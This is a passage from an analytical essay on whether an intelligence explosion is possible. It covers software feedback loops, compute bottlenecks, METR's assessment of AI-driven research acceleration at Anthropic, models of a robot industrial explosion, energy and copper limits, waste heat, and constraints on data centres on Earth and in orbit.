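The software loop will probably start first, since it is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own staff at work. It also has the shortest delay, so it could produce the most sudden change. The slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating, because a factory that builds factories does not depend on new ideas. If software progress stalled, chips and robots could still drive an explosion later, though it would start slowly.

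The odds don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles. For software, they rest on an estimate that doubling the research input yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the standard model, progress accelerates when that figure is above 1, and the range includes values well below and well above 1.

Forethought's estimate of the maximum speed is harder to accept. At that speed, effective compute would double about once a day, compared with about every three months in recent years. If each round took three months of training, every new model would have to improve on the last by 90 doublings, a factor of 10²⁷, far more than the software loop could deliver. Progress could be that fast only if the rounds became much shorter. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training, is already quicker, and the three authors expect delays to shrink during an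 explosion, though nobody knows by how much.

### Would scarce computing power stall the software loop?

AI researchers need chips both to think and to test their ideas by training models. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million brilliant researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose computing and research labour start at one unit each, count equally, and together produce one unit of research effort. If σ = 2, raising labour to 100 units while computing stays at one raises research effort to about 30, and adding more labour continues to raise it substantially. If σ = 0.5, the same increase raises research effort to just under 2, and even infinite labour would raise it only to 2. Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing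 limits research effort, however much intelligence is added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this to a software-only explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires that good ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, it requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of human researchers would have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

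They then tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If firms responded by buying much more computing per researcher, the two inputs must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. This approach gave an estimate for σ of 2.58, well above the level needed for an explosion.

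But the experiments also got bigger. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need to test it near the size of the best current models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which they counted the near-frontier experiments a firm could afford instead of its computing power. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. In this version σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

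The two answers are very far apart, and the data, which include only 27 observations, are not enough to show which is right. For research computing, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments a firm could afford never changed, but the second version depends on that number. They warn that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong.

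Later work has narrowed the dispute only a little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour in research, but leaves the other uses of computing to future work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of extra AI labour, and that computing has not held it back. This is evidence against the tightest bottlenecks, since in the example with σ = 0.5, doubling the research effort through labour alone would have required infinitely many researchers. But Davidson finds it plausible that computing will become a bottleneck later, and regards an explosion as far from inevitable. He adds that some new methods may only work, or only be discovered, on larger models, in which case progress would depend on building more data centres even if AI researchers were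 plentiful.

### Thorstad's and Chalmers's obstacles

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Growth would have to stay fast over many rounds of self-improvement, and he thought this was an extraordinary claim that its defenders had supported with too little evidence.

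One of his reasons was that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had calculated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. This is strong evidence against steady progress from a fixed team, but weaker evidence against an explosion, in which the number of researchers grows with the technology. The number of researchers doubled about four times in that period and the number of transistors on a chip about 21 times, so each doubling of researchers produced roughly five doublings of transistors. Forethought uses a similar figure to argue that progress in chip design would accelerate. It expects a lower return from thinking alone, because some of the past gains came from spending on equipment.

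Thorstad also pointed to physical constraints on chips and to bottlenecks, where one slow step limits the whole process. The minimum generation time is one such bottleneck, and it does limit the process as he says. It prevents runaway growth, but not a long period of very fast growth.

He also objected that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, steady gains in rating require repeatedly multiplying the computing power. But this depends on how intelligence is measured. As Ord points out, the Elo ratings used in chess are logarithms of a player's underlying strength. The same programs improve linearly in Elo points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. No one has a natural unit of intelligence that would settle which description is right. The choice of scale matters less for a singularity, because when a quantity goes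 to infinity, its logarithm does too.

David Chalmers had considered the possible obstacles more sympathetically in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Some concern the process of improvement. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level, human-level AI might be unable to improve itself, or each gain might lead to a smaller one. Chalmers saw no reason to think that people are near the limit. Against diminishing returns, he noted that Alan Turing and an average person differ fairly little in design ability but hugely in what they design. Thorstad replied that such comparisons cover only a narrow range around human ability. That seems right, because whether the rounds of improvement add up to a finite time depends on the entire sequence, so strong returns over one stretch don't determine whether the total is finite.

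Chalmers also considered whether the abilities that improve would be the ones that matter. Ord makes this worry concrete when discussing measurement. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, so efficiency could keep rising while performance stays flat on work that a program can't grade. Some measures could even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose engineers rate an AI by how long it works on a set of tasks, on average, between mistakes. If its accuracy on those tasks rises from 99.9% to 100%, the measure becomes infinite.

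The remaining obstacles on Chalmers's list lie outside the machines. A disaster or a shortage of resources could interrupt the process, or people could decide not to go on. He thought a lack of will was more likely to prevent a singularity than a lack of ability. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, while his own company was speeding up.

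### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and staff interviews. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

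Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main numbers. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less precise overall and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, again with much uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because a speed-up for one person does not translate into an equal speed-up for the company.

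The acceleration is hard to see from outside the AI labs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at released models could attribute the recent gains to a single jump, which the unreleased models rule out. Public data does offer some support for acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

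These findings fit the second of Ord's phases, in which AI takes over research and the growth rate rises. METR learned that AI was still mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers and made few fully independent contributions, so much of that phase may still be ahead. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

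Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also read the report as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. In a securities filing a few days earlier, Anthropic had said only that it might be about to meet the threshold.

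The extrapolation depends on the speed-ups compounding. Solomonoff's timetable predicts that the pace will double in the first round, but a single lasting speed-up could produce the same doubling. Even a growth rate that kept rising would not show that progress becomes infinite in finite time. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued for ever, growth would keep accelerating, but the quantity would be finite on every date.

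METR warned that the index might overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks in general overstate what AI can do. According to Naam, data from inside OpenAI and Google shows that AI can handle much shorter pieces of real research than the benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts had predicted. This finding doesn't refute METR's result, since it involves a different company and a different measure, but it is a good reason not to apply "twice as fast" to all research. METR also listed reasons why it might have underestimated the change, including the chance that further automation would bring another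 speedup.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even people who saw all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question how far METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

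Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training on checkable tasks. A benchmark index can rise faster because each round of development produces a larger improvement or because rounds have become shorter, and only shorter rounds could bring a singularity closer. If the time to train a new model fell from three months to one month and then to a week, Solomonoff's timetable would deserve much more serious attention than it does while training still takes months.

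## Factories that copy themselves: energy and materials

Making more chips requires more factories, power stations and mines, which people take years to build. Robots might build them much faster. If AI could control robots well enough to do all physical work, robots could build factories that make more robots, which could then build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The scenario includes the physical construction that Good and Vinge mostly left out, so it is a good test of whether a superintelligence could become independent of material supply.

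### Three stages and a first doubling

Forethought expects the explosion to pass through three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, for example through phones with cameras and microphones. Better workers, better-run firms and an influx of former office staff could together raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the human workers. No single robot copies itself, but a large set of factories can collectively make every part of another set.
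3. Very small machines take over production, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. This is the nanotechnology that Kurzweil expected in the 2020s.

Forethought estimates that the first doubling of the robot stock in the second stage would take about a year, compared with six years for the world's most recent doubling. One estimate starts from American manufacturers, which produce goods each year worth about half their physical capital. At that rate the capital could copy itself in about two years, and good AI management might make that two to four times faster. The other estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that works day and night at twice the average human pace. It would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But a robot only costs that much if its maker can use existing factories. Building new ones stretches the doubling time to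 one or two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one. Because these corrections are so large, the agreement between the two estimates is weak support for either.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Experience in other industries suggests that the robot stock would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, as it has in the economy as a whole, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each and the next three three months each. If doubling times kept shrinking this way, they would add up to six years, and growth would end in a mathematical singularity, as in Solomonoff's timetable. Forethought expects doubling times to stop shrinking when they reach days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so fairly complicated things with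 brains can multiply that fast.

### The fastest growth the tables allow

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used much more detailed data to estimate the first doubling. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of a series, he used the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

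For example, suppose an economy makes only machines, and $100 worth of machines makes $120 worth of new ones a year. Production uses up $45 worth of the new machines, and another $15 worth replaces machines that wear out. The remaining $60 worth adds to the stock, which grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months.

Binder did the same for 398 industries at once. If x is the list of their yearly outputs, then

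x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is what the industries use up as inputs, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and Bx is the stock of equipment and buildings they need. To grow at rate g, they must add gBx to that stock every year. Consumers get nothing because all output goes back into production. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest g. Reaching it requires one particular mix of industries. Machinery, for example, would have to rise from 1.1% of American output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%.

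The equation has no term for workers. Binder replaced them with computing and $30,000 robots, and treated both as additional kinds of equipment. They cost only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing mix.

His central result is a growth rate of 0.788 a year, which gives a doubling time of ln 2/0.788 = 0.88 years, or under eleven months. This assumes that factories run around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic pauses for maintenance. At American factories' actual operating hours, doubling would take about 15 months. In the pessimistic case, which combines those hours with a tenfold higher cost of replacing workers, it would take just over two years.

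The actual American economy grows far more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Binder notes that Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces what has worn out.

The table shows how the central result changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change to the central case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
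| None | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Oil and gas production needs five times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| All mining and drilling needs ten times the equipment | 0.32 | 26 months |
| New buildings stand idle for two years | 0.49 | 17 months |
| Solar panels with four hours of batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Nuclear power, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |

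Poorer metal ores would barely slow growth, because mining is a small part of the economy. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

The faster an economy grows, the more output it loses to construction time. At a rate of 0.8 a year, the economy would grow fivefold during a two-year building project, while the steel and machinery in the unfinished factory produced nothing. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could match that.

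Oil is the only fuel that would soon run out, since building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of it. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so the economy would have to switch to electricity. The solar figure in the table is too favourable, because four hours of batteries cannot power factories through the night. A reader pointed this out in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and Binder agreed. In his later article, he estimated that an electrified economy would take closer to two years to double at today's production costs.

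When Binder combined doubled mining and fuel costs with short delays, output doubled in 14 months. If people also consumed a substantial share of the output, the doubling time rose to about 26 months. Even if all mining and drilling needed twenty times the equipment, output would double in about four years. The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Within the model, no plausible error about ores or building times would slow growth to today's rate.

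Getting started would take longer because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

He also expects growth to speed up once production methods change. Robots need no offices or driver's cabs, and cheap labour would make some old methods attractive again. For example, a 1947 steel mill employed more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne. He estimates that these changes, without any new technology, would give a doubling time of four to eight months.

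### Energy payback time

An economy cannot keep growing faster than its energy supply. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days.

Payback time limits the rate of growth. Suppose all the energy from N panels goes into making more panels. With a payback time of T, the number of panels grows as dN/dt = N/T, so it doubles every T ln 2, or about 0.69T. A ten-day payback time therefore allows at most one doubling a week.

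Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because they contain enough material to survive outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, almost all of a panel's value would come from the energy it produced while new. Binder therefore designed a solar power system to last one year. Its panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick that rolls out over the ground. Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, capture sunlight. Batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and release it by letting the iron rust.

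Building the system with these batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt of steady power it supplies. One watt is one joule a second, so the system produces as much energy as was used to build it in about 900,000 seconds, or a little over ten days.

That figure leaves out the factories that make the panels, batteries and cables. An aluminium smelting pot, for example, has to run for 16 days before the energy used to make its metal equals the energy used to build the pot. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because a pot runs for years. In a fast-growing one most pots are new. If g is the growth rate per day, counting the factories raises the payback time to 10.4 + 154g days. Growth can then be no faster than

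g = 1/(10.4 + 154g)

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, which means a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Slow transport between the steps could raise it to about a month.

This is an upper limit, and nobody has built the system it describes. Manufacturers do not yet make the perovskite film on a large scale. A catalyst in the battery would have to last a year, but tests have covered only hundreds of hours. Binder also relied on Anthropic's AI model Claude to work out the lightest plant that could do each job. Most importantly, the calculation covers only energy. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and he considers it plausible that their production would grow more slowly than the power supply.

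Still, the result falls in the same range of days to weeks that Forethought got from flies and rats. Nanotechnology would not easily avoid this limit, because molecular machines that ran at night or far from their panels would also need batteries and power lines. If they worked only where the sunlight fell, the energy limit would allow doubling times of several days. The products that Kurzweil expected from nanotechnology would still take energy to make, and collecting that energy would take time.

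### Copper

Iodine and caesium, both ingredients of the perovskite, would be the first materials to run short for this solar power system. Known reserves would run out at around 100 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), two to three doublings above the energy people use now. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium. Copper is harder to avoid, because the cables and converters need it.

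| Steady solar power | Copper needed (million tonnes) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 18 TW, about today's total energy use | 16 | about eight months of mining |
| 100 TW | 88 | 9% of known reserves |
| 1,000 TW | 884 | 90% of known reserves |
| 6,000 TW, with panels on all land | 5,269 | about all the copper in known and undiscovered deposits |

The rest of the economy would need copper much sooner. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines by present methods would require mining another 800 million tonnes, out of known reserves of 980 million.

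The ore would also get worse. Typical copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. By the time the economy was ten times its present size, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary minerals instead of forming separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock. Getting them out takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy that doubled every year would be close to that 0.1% threshold in three or four years.

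Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. For the same current, an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one but weighs half as much, and aluminium is the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust. A copper shortage would therefore force engineers to change their designs, which might slow growth for a while but would not have to stop it.

Pueyo (2018) argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that this holds for materials in general. With sufficiently advanced technology, every shortage of a mineral becomes a shortage of energy, because anyone with enough energy can recover even atoms scattered through rock or rubbish.

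### Sunlight and waste heat

People use about 18 TW of energy, according to the physicist Thomas Murphy in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 TW, so human use is about 0.01% of it. Thirteen doublings would raise human use to about 147,000 TW, close to all of that sunlight. This would take around 400 years at the historical growth rate of about 2.3% a year, 13 years at one doubling a year, and about seven months at one doubling every 16 days. These times assume a robot economy that already uses as much energy as the whole world does now, so a few robot factories would need many more than thirteen doublings.

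The climate would become unbearable sooner. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to get warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimated the warming as

ΔT = T₀[(1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A)))^¼ − 1]

where T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin, Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share of it that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. At present Q is about 0.04 watts per square metre, tiny compared with the 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added.

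Balbi and Lingam used two thresholds: warming of about 6 °C, which might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and warming of about 42 °C, which could make the planet lose much of its liquid water. By their formula, waste heat would have to reach about 20 watts per square metre, or 500 times today's level, to cause the first, and about 170 watts per square metre to cause the second. Those levels are only nine and twelve doublings away. If energy use grew by 1% a year, a planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of when that growth began. An industrial explosion could produce the same heat in about a decade. The model is very simple, but its errors matter less when growth is this fast, because a factor-of-two error changes the date by only one doubling.

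Solar power adds less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Only the light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected adds heat. For perfect panels, the added heat equals 30% of the power they produce, which allows fewer than two more doublings. Real panels waste most of the light they absorb, so they need more area and the advantage shrinks. Mirrors or panels in space could send more power to Earth, but that power would also add heat.

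Past this point, an economy could grow only by using energy away from the Earth. The Sun's output is about 44 doublings above present human use. The next 37 or so doublings would require the output of every star in the Milky Way. Murphy points out that light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so yearly doubling cannot continue that far without breaking the laws of physics.

More intelligence could increase the output from each joule. Pueyo expects the limits to loosen just after superintelligence arrives, but warns that faster growth could quickly use up the gain. If output doubled every year, a tenfold improvement in energy efficiency would postpone the limit by just over three years. Greater efficiency can also raise total energy use by making products cheaper, so people buy more of them.

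Economic value might keep growing after energy use stopped growing, for example through online services. Murphy doubts this could last long. If half the economy depended on physical resources, and the economy grew tenfold in a century while those resources stayed fixed, their share of it would fall to 5%, and after another century to 0.5%. Food and energy would become almost free, so a single rich person could buy up the supply and raise the price. This is a good reason to doubt that the economy could grow forever in money terms, but it doesn't limit how good the ideas could become.

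### Chip factories and hidden bottlenecks

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, because making them is extremely complicated and the equipment takes a long time to arrive, so more money might not speed up production much. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a robot economy needs, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by starting to expand earlier. But he had not studied the question in detail, and conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his larger sectors. Another reader suggested that only the most advanced chips, which need extreme-ultraviolet lithography, would be hard to make in much greater numbers.

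Binder's reply addresses the cost of chip factories better than the difficulty of building them. Input-output tables record what a chip maker spent on equipment in 2017, but not whether its suppliers could have delivered twice as many lithography machines the following year. The same problem could arise with any specialised part that has few makers and is averaged in with the rest of its industry.

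AI workers could also need more computing than he assumed. He used a common estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. He accepted that growth could slow considerably if AI workers needed a thousand times as much computing, but he expected the problem to fade as AI became cheaper to run.

Some tasks might be impossible to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran out of people. The argument works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but much less well for tasks that require long training, such as repairing a lithography machine.

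Binder treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years, and doubts that regulation could stop the process, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that banned them. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) replies that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but very little about how likely it is. That seems right. Binder assumes full automation from the start, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion* he writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. His tables cannot settle that disagreement, because it depends on what robots can do.

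### What robots could do in 2026

IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a factory near Mount Fuji where the Japanese company FANUC has had robots assembling other robots 24 hours a day since 2001. This has not led to explosive growth, because assembly is only one step in a factory copying itself. The factory does not mine ore, smelt steel or build a second factory.

The hardware for many of the other steps already exists. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater and perform surgery. Robot prices are falling towards the level used in the calculation. In August 2026 Binder reported that the Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and that Tesla was aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. His figure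 of $30,000 per robot is therefore a reasonable guess, and the result would hold even at ten times that price.

Control is much further behind. Binder reports that language models could run robot arms, fly drones and direct robot dogs, and that robots trained on recordings of human operators could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He expects any AI that can do all remote office work to also be able to operate machinery, but wrote that current systems were not close to that level. To start Forethought's second stage, AI would have to run mines, smelters and building sites without human workers, and repair the machines when they broke down.

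## Data centres on Earth and in orbit: what AI computing needs today

Until robots can build factories and power stations, AI can grow only as fast as people supply it with electricity, chips and buildings. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), a little over 1.5% of all electricity use. The total grew by 17% in a year, and by 50% at AI-focused data centres. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the IEA's November forecast puts data centre use at 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI sites responsible for about three-quarters of the increase.

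Better efficiency has not stopped this growth. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, and people are asking for more of both.

Even 1,000 TWh would be only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. The shortages come mostly from how long it takes to make the equipment and connect a site to the grid.

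### Memory runs short first

The waits and limits in this table come from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

| What a new AI data centre needs | Wait or limit |
|---|---|
| Transformers | two to three years |
| Gas turbines | about five years |
| Grid connection | five to ten years in many places |
| High-bandwidth memory | short until at least late 2027, with enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year |

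The longest waits are for power, but memory limits the industry as a whole. A company that can't get a grid connection can generate its own power or build somewhere else, but an AI chip can't work without memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Making it takes three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. The leading AI systems had under 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and will have over 1,000 by 2027. Memory stocks fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' supply a year later, and it takes about two years to bring a new chip factory into operation.

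The limit of 25 GW a year is too low for recent growth to continue at the same rate. Asianet Newsable reports that the 93 purpose-built AI data centres the IEA tracks grew tenfold in 24 months, to 17 GW in September 2026. Another tenfold rise in the next 24 months would add about 150 GW, three times the 50 GW that memory makers could equip in that time.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 was advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. TSMC expanded its packaging lines during 2025, and memory then became the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects this to continue through 2027 and thinks advanced processors are likely to become scarcer too. The four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get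 more by outbidding phone makers. That will become harder as their share grows. Binder conceded that his industry averages might hide bottlenecks like these.

Chip factories also depend on helium to cool their equipment, and no substitute works as well. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Chip makers have kept production going by using stockpiled helium and buying from other suppliers.

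### Power, land and water

American companies are planning their own gas power stations because of the grid queues. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), counts 47 GW of such projects. Satellite images suggest that only about a fifth have started clearing land or building. A site that makes its own power needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, because its load swings sharply and the supply must never fail. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030.

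Most large AI sites are also near cities. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Concerns about the environment and electricity prices have become another constraint. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 American projects worth $98 billion were delayed or refused.

Water affects the location of data centres more than their total capacity. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a 1 GW site that relied entirely on evaporation would use about 36,000 tonnes a day. That would be a serious problem in a dry region, but sealed cooling systems need far less water. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) puts water and utilities at only 1–3% of the cost of building a site.

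### The plans for orbit

A data centre in orbit would need no land, water or grid connection, so it is a practical test of whether computing can escape the Earth's limits. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an NVIDIA H100 chip in November 2025 and ran one of Google's AI models on it. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run a model from Alibaba, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

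Google launched the first prototype for its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. The refrigerator-sized satellite carries four of Google's AI chips. Mediasat's *Google sends prototype satellite for space data centers into orbit* (2026) reports that heat limits the chips to 15-minute sessions of simple queries, and that the project's leader, Travis Beals, called the mission "a very minimal test". The satellite's solar panels produce about one kilowatt, a millionth of what a large data centre uses. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* describes Google's eventual goal of flying clusters of 81 satellites within a one-kilometre radius.

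On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for a computing network called Starmind. SpaceX now has about 11,000 satellites in orbit. Elon Musk, who runs the company, has promised the first Starmind launch in the last quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. The licence requires SpaceX to have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

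Each Starmind satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million of them would produce at most 250 gigawatts, about 1.4% of the energy people use today. An FCC notice about SpaceX's application explains the Kardashev scale, on which a Type II civilisation uses all the energy its star gives off. The complete Starmind network's output would have to double about 50 times to match the Sun's.

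### Sunlight and cooling

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. A satellite that follows the line between day and night around the Earth almost never enters the Earth's shadow. Forethought estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The satellite also needs no large batteries for the night.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and with no air or water to carry it away, the satellite has to radiate it. A perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. For a gigawatt and a radiator at 300 kelvin (27 °C), the sum is:

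5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 459 watts per square metre from each side

2 × 459 ≈ 919 watts per square metre of two-sided panel

10⁹ ÷ 919 ≈ 1.1 million square metres, or 1.1 square kilometres

This leaves out any heat the panel absorbs. If it faced the Sun, it would take in about 1,360 watts per square metre, more than it gives off at this temperature, so engineers turn radiators edge-on to the Sun. In a low orbit, radiators also absorb some heat and reflected sunlight from the Earth.

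The solar panels have to be larger than the radiators. At 30% efficiency they yield about 400 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt takes 2.5 square kilometres of panel. Real satellites need larger panels and radiators. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) allows for ageing panels and other losses, and its figures scale up to 5.6 square kilometres of solar panel and 2.5 of radiator per gigawatt of computing. Chips that ran nearer the Landauer limit would need less of both, because they would do the same computing with less power.

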